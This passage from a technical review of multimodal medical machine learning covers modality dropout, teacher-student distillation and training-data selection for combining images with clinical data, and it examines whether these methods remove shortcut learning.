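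One program had supplied both the scores for these controls and the labels for training the generator, so its errors could have made the two agree. The researchers repeated the test with scores from a second program, and the audit was right for all 12 classifiers, though both programs had been trained on the same collection of expert labels. For regression, the second program yielded only 37 matched pairs for training, too few for a test. The counts of 16 and 12 overstate the evidence, because the four classifiers for each sign were trained on the same pairs.

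An audit must also avoid finding signs that a classifier has not learned. Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, which left nothing real to learn. Under the rule for positive controls, four would have counted as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment network detector. A classifier's response to an edit must therefore be both statistically significant and clearly larger than the response of a classifier trained on shuffled labels.

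The real melanoma classifiers responded more strongly to the pigmentation dial. Turning it up raised the log-odds of melanoma in all 15 classifiers trained on the main dataset, by 3.12 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 23. The researchers compared six real classifiers with the shuffled ones, adjusting for how widely each classifier's scores vary. The average effect was 1.01 in the real classifiers and 0.23 in the shuffled ones, 95 per cent of which stayed below 0.88.

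The pigmentation dial changes more than pigmentation, so Rahman and colleagues estimated how much each measured change contributed to the effect. The veil accounted for 3 to 18 per cent, while pigmentation and overall colour each contributed more, in similar amounts. But the measured changes explained at most 29 per cent of the variation in the classifiers' responses. The classifiers clearly respond to something the dial changes, though much of it could be colour or a feature nobody measured.

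## Training with one input withheld

The audits described so far examine finished models. Several research groups instead change the training to stop a model from depending on one input. The simplest method is modality dropout, which withholds either the image or the clinical data in a random share of the training cases, so that the model has to predict the diagnosis from the other input.

### How a missing input changes the loss

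Ordinary joint training leaves too little error to train the encoder for the harder input, and dropout brings that error back. Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. For a patient who has the disease, it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the disease. Suppose a model gives a patient with pneumonia these probabilities:

| Inputs | Probability of pneumonia | Loss |
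|---|---|---|
| X-ray and answers | 95% | 0.051 |
| Answers only | 90% | 0.105 |
| X-ray only | 55% | 0.598 |

Joint training counts only the first loss, so it has almost nothing left to correct. If the software withholds one input in 30 per cent of cases, and picks either with equal chance, the average loss is

0.70 × 0.051 + 0.15 × 0.105 + 0.15 × 0.598 = 0.141.

Nearly two thirds of this comes from the X-ray-only cases, so training now works mainly on the neglected encoder.

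Gu, Saito and Ma, in *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout*, a paper for the 2025 MICCAI conference on medical imaging, leave nothing to chance and count all three losses for every case:

loss = −ln p(both) − λ × [ln p(image only) + ln p(clinical data only)].

They set λ to 1, which gives 0.754 in the example. Making three predictions per case would take a lot of compute with a large network, but they kept the encoders fixed and trained only the small network that joins them. For a missing input, they used a placeholder with values learned during training instead of the usual zeros.

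The method was tested on chest CT scans with health records. One task was to detect a blood clot in the lung, and another was to predict lung cancer within a year. The table gives AUCs.

| Training | Clot, both inputs | Clot, CT only | Cancer, both inputs | CT only, cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint loss only | 0.837 | not reported | 0.919 | not reported |
| Random dropout | 0.836 | 0.797 | 0.917 | 0.707 |
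| All three losses | 0.838 | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0.738 |
| All three losses, placeholders and extra pretraining | 0.842 | 0.801 | 0.926 | 0.780 |

Training with all three losses made little difference when both inputs were present, though it took about 50 passes through the data instead of 300. The largest gain was in predicting cancer from the CT alone. Although the full model could predict cancer from a scan, the scan added only 0.001 to the 0.925 scored by a model given only the clinical data.

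Gu, Saito and Ma attribute the strength of the clinical data to measurements of size and shape. If radiologists took those measurements from the scans, the clinical data already contain an expert's reading of the image, as the checklist signs do for skin lesions.

### Hiding X-rays and clinical data by degrees

Caruso, Guarrasi and Soda (2026), in *Resilient Vision-Tabular Multimodal Learning under Modality Missingness*, combined dropout with a network that leaves missing inputs out of its calculations. They paired 62,071 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR with ten facts from the emergency department: age, sex, ethnicity, six vital signs and a short description of the complaint. The model predicted 14 labels, including pneumonia and fluid around the lung. During training, they withheld one input in 30 per cent of cases.

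In one experiment, they hid the X-rays or the clinical data of up to 75 per cent of the training patients and tested with both inputs. In the other, they trained on complete data and hid one input for up to 100 per cent of the test patients. They compared three simpler methods: replacing the missing input with zeros, keeping the larger of the two encoders' values at each position (max pooling), and switching between separate models. The table shows the average AUC at the extremes.

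| Method | Nothing hidden | Training: 75% of clinical data hidden | Training: 75% of X-rays hidden | Test: all clinical data hidden | Test: all X-rays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caruso and colleagues | 0.826 | 0.822 | 0.806 | 0.801 | 0.718 |
| Zeros | 0.820 | 0.673 | 0.751 | 0.683 | 0.690 |
| Max pooling | 0.823 | 0.825 | 0.578 | 0.808 | 0.646 |
| Separate models | 0.820 | 0.812 | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.723 |

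In Caruso and colleagues' results, max pooling did slightly better than their method whenever clinical data were missing at test time, and a separate clinical model did slightly better when there were no X-rays at all. This contradicts their claim that the method consistently outperforms the others. Its advantage is that it never failed badly, whereas max pooling and replacing missing data with zeros each did in some conditions.

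We don't know how much of this is due to dropout, because none of the comparisons removed dropout alone. The researchers also credit dropout and masking with preventing the model from overfitting to "modality-specific shortcuts", but they did not test for shortcuts. Half of the patients had no description of their complaint, and 36 per cent had no recorded temperature. The model may still detect which values are missing, even though they are left out of the calculation.

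### Where X-rays helped in intensive care

Caruso and colleagues hid inputs at random, but hospitals usually have a reason for not taking an X-ray. In *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied real gaps in the data as well. They compared 14 ways of combining chest X-rays with hourly measurements from the health record, using 26,947 intensive care stays from a Boston hospital. Only 7,149 of those stays had a suitable X-ray.

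With complete data, combining X-rays with the record helped most in identifying which of 25 conditions a patient had. The best combined method had an AUPRC (the average share of alarms that are correct across all levels of sensitivity) of 0.495, compared with 0.472 for the record alone and 0.400 for the X-ray alone. Gains in predicting death or length of stay were smaller and often not statistically significant.

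| Condition | Record only | X-ray only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.742 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 0.310 | 0.378 | 0.406 |
| Pneumonia | 0.470 | 0.412 | 0.500 |
| Sepsis | 0.566 | 0.417 | 0.576 |
| Conduction disorders of the heart | 0.508 | 0.648 | 0.694 |

The last column somewhat overstates performance because it shows the best of 14 results. Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that heart failure shows in both the X-ray and the record, while sepsis shows mainly in vital signs and blood tests.

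This explanation does not fit conduction disorders, which are faults in the heart's electrical signals. X-rays cannot show those signals, but they do show the pacemakers that doctors implant to treat some of these disorders. The network may therefore have recognised the treatment. Yin and colleagues removed treatments such as dialysis from the records to prevent label leakage, but pacemakers would still be visible in the X-rays. They did not test whether the network used the pacemakers.

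More complex architectures did not correct the imbalance between the inputs. Across the 25 conditions, six of the 14 combined methods had a worse average rank than a network using only the record. The two best methods, InfoReg and AUG, have fairly simple architectures but change the training: InfoReg slows early learning from the richer input, and AUG gives the weaker input extra training. Their lead was small, with InfoReg scoring 0.495 and simply joining the two encoders' outputs scoring 0.489.

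When Yin and colleagues included hospital stays without an X-ray, the best combination of X-ray and record beat the record alone by only 0.009, compared with 0.023 when those stays were excluded. When the researchers hid up to 80 per cent of the X-rays, InfoReg and AUG lost accuracy more slowly than two methods designed for missing inputs. Coping with a missing X-ray and learning enough from the available ones are evidently separate problems.

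### Making images and notes agree

*UniMod*, the glaucoma study by Gu and colleagues, applies the three losses to a vision-language model. The software blocks the text part of the network from reading the image, so that the text-only prediction uses only the text. Two further loss terms act on the network's representations of each input. One reduces the squared distance between the representations of a patient's image and note. The other brings the representations of patients with the same diagnosis closer together, separately for images and for notes.

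On the glaucoma data, UniMod's AUC of 0.850 was only slightly above the 0.837 of Gradient Blending, an existing method that reweights the loss for each input. The researchers also used chest X-rays and radiology reports from CheXpert Plus to detect fluid around the lung.

| Training | AUC, fluid around the lung |
|---|---|
| Image only | 0.909 |
| Text only | 0.961 |
| Standard joint training | 0.908 |
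| Gradient Blending | 0.919 |
| UniMod | 0.966 |

UniMod was the only joint method to beat the text-only model on the chest data, by 0.005. The researchers had deleted every sentence containing "effusion" or "pleural fluid" from the reports, so the text-only model must have used other clues to reach 0.961, perhaps mentions of a chest drain.

UniMod made the image more useful by itself. With standard training, the AUC from the chest X-ray alone was 0.33, worse than guessing and 0.58 below the AUC from text. UniMod reduced that gap to 0.06. It is less clear which part of the method helps most. Gu and colleagues say it is the separate losses, but replacing them with a method that rebalances the training signals lowered performance by only 0.008 on the glaucoma data. Removing either alignment term lowered it by 0.012 or 0.015.

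Alignment also carries a risk, because it rewards the network for encoding anything a patient's image and note have in common, including the clinic they came from. If a clinic has its own camera and note template, the network can bring the two representations closer by encoding the clinic in both.

### Learning from a teacher with the full questionnaire

Barua and colleagues used a different method for skin lesions when the questionnaire is missing at test time. They first trained a large "teacher" network on photographs with all the recorded answers. A "student" network about a ninth of the size then learned from the same photographs with a random share of the answers hidden, from none to all. This is called privileged-information distillation, because the teacher has information that the student lacks.

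The student learns half from the true diagnosis and half from the teacher's probabilities, which also show what other diagnoses are plausible. The software first flattens the probabilities by taking square roots and rescaling. For example, 90, 9 and 1 per cent become 70, 22 and 7 per cent, so the less likely diagnoses count for more. The table gives the student's balanced accuracy on PAD-UFES-20.

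| Student's training | No questionnaire | Full questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, no teacher | 48.7% | 77.1% |
| All answers, with teacher | 43.5% | 80.1% |
| Answers hidden at random, no teacher | 67.5% | 73.3% |
| Answers hidden at random, with teacher | 70.6% | 78.4% |

Hiding questionnaire answers during training made the student model robust to missing answers. Copying the teacher model added an average of 4.7 points when answers were hidden, but it did not improve how well a student that had always trained with the full questionnaire performed without one.

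A student model also learns its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher treated blank fields as a sign of a benign lesion, the probabilities used to train the student reflect that shortcut, even when patients' answers are withheld from the student.

### Choosing cases that need the image

Instead of withholding inputs, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ViCoR*, select training cases in which the image matters. For each case, they calculate the gradient, which describes how the model's weights would change if it trained on that case. They do this once with the real image and once with the average of all images in the dataset. The difference, called the residual, is the part of the learning that depends on the particular image. Leaving aside limits on extreme values, the score is

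size of residual × ln(1 + size of average-image gradient ÷ size of residual) × (1 − cosine of the angle between them).

Suppose a model has two weights, and the average image gives a gradient of (3, 0). If the real image gives (3, 4), the residual is (0, 4) and the score is 4 × ln(1.75) × 1 = 2.2. If the real image gives (3, 0.1), the score is 0.3, because the model would learn nearly the same thing without the image. The method then favours concise answers in standard medical terms and avoids near-duplicates.

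The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B on the selected fifth of three collections and averaged its scores on four medical benchmarks.

| Training collection | All cases | Random 20% | Best rival selection, 20% | ViCoR, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMeX-ThinkVG | 62.3 | 61.6 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| S-Chain | 62.5 | 50.4 | 62.5 | 63.1 |
| CXR-CounterFact | 61.6 | 62.1 | 62.3 | 65.3 |

Training on a fifth of the data therefore worked better than training on all of it, although some of the gain may come from cleaner answers. But the score measures only whether the image affects learning, and a hospital marker in the image that predicts the diagnosis also affects it. ViCoR could favour cases that teach the model this kind of shortcut.

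### Whether the shortcuts remain

Withholding the questionnaire can make a model more likely to learn a marker. In the hospital from the first section, 14 per cent of patients have pneumonia, including 50 per cent of those with a portable-machine marker and 5 per cent of the rest. A model that predicts the overall rate for every patient has an average loss of 0.405, and using the marker lowers this to 0.297. If the questionnaire settled every diagnosis, the marker would add nothing when the questionnaire was present. Dropout removes the questionnaire from some cases, and in those the marker improves the predictions. Sourget and colleagues had a similar concern about models that lack clinical context.

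A shortcut in the questionnaire can also survive dropout. Dropout trains the model to predict without the answers, but when they are present, the loss still rewards using any clue they contain. A model that can read an image may also fail to use it when text is available. In the swap tests by Restrepo and colleagues, GPT-5 could read many X-rays when given no text, but still followed a report from another patient.

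The studies differ in how closely they looked at this.

| Study | Inputs withheld or changed at test time | Check on cues within an input |
|---|---|---|
| Gu, Saito and Ma | CT or clinical data | None |
| Caruso and colleagues | X-ray or clinical data | None |
| Yin and colleagues | X-ray | None |
| Gu and colleagues (UniMod) | Image or text | None, though they removed disease names from the text |
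| Barua and colleagues | Questionnaire | Heat maps for three lesions |
| Gan and colleagues | Image and regions within it | Dependence on the regions that contain the evidence |

The drift towards hair and ink did not appear in Barua and colleagues' heat maps for the student model trained with hidden answers, but three lesions are too few to show that the training prevents it. Gan and colleagues, who come closest to a real test, report that their selection made models depend more on the image and on the regions that hold the evidence, though a model could still come to depend more on a marker at the same time.

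None of these studies planted a known shortcut and checked whether the training removed it. Researchers could do this with Palepu and Beam's stamped X-rays by adding truthful symptom answers, training one model with dropout and one without, and then moving the stamps to patients without the disease. If the model trained with dropout lost more accuracy, dropout would have increased its reliance on the stamps.
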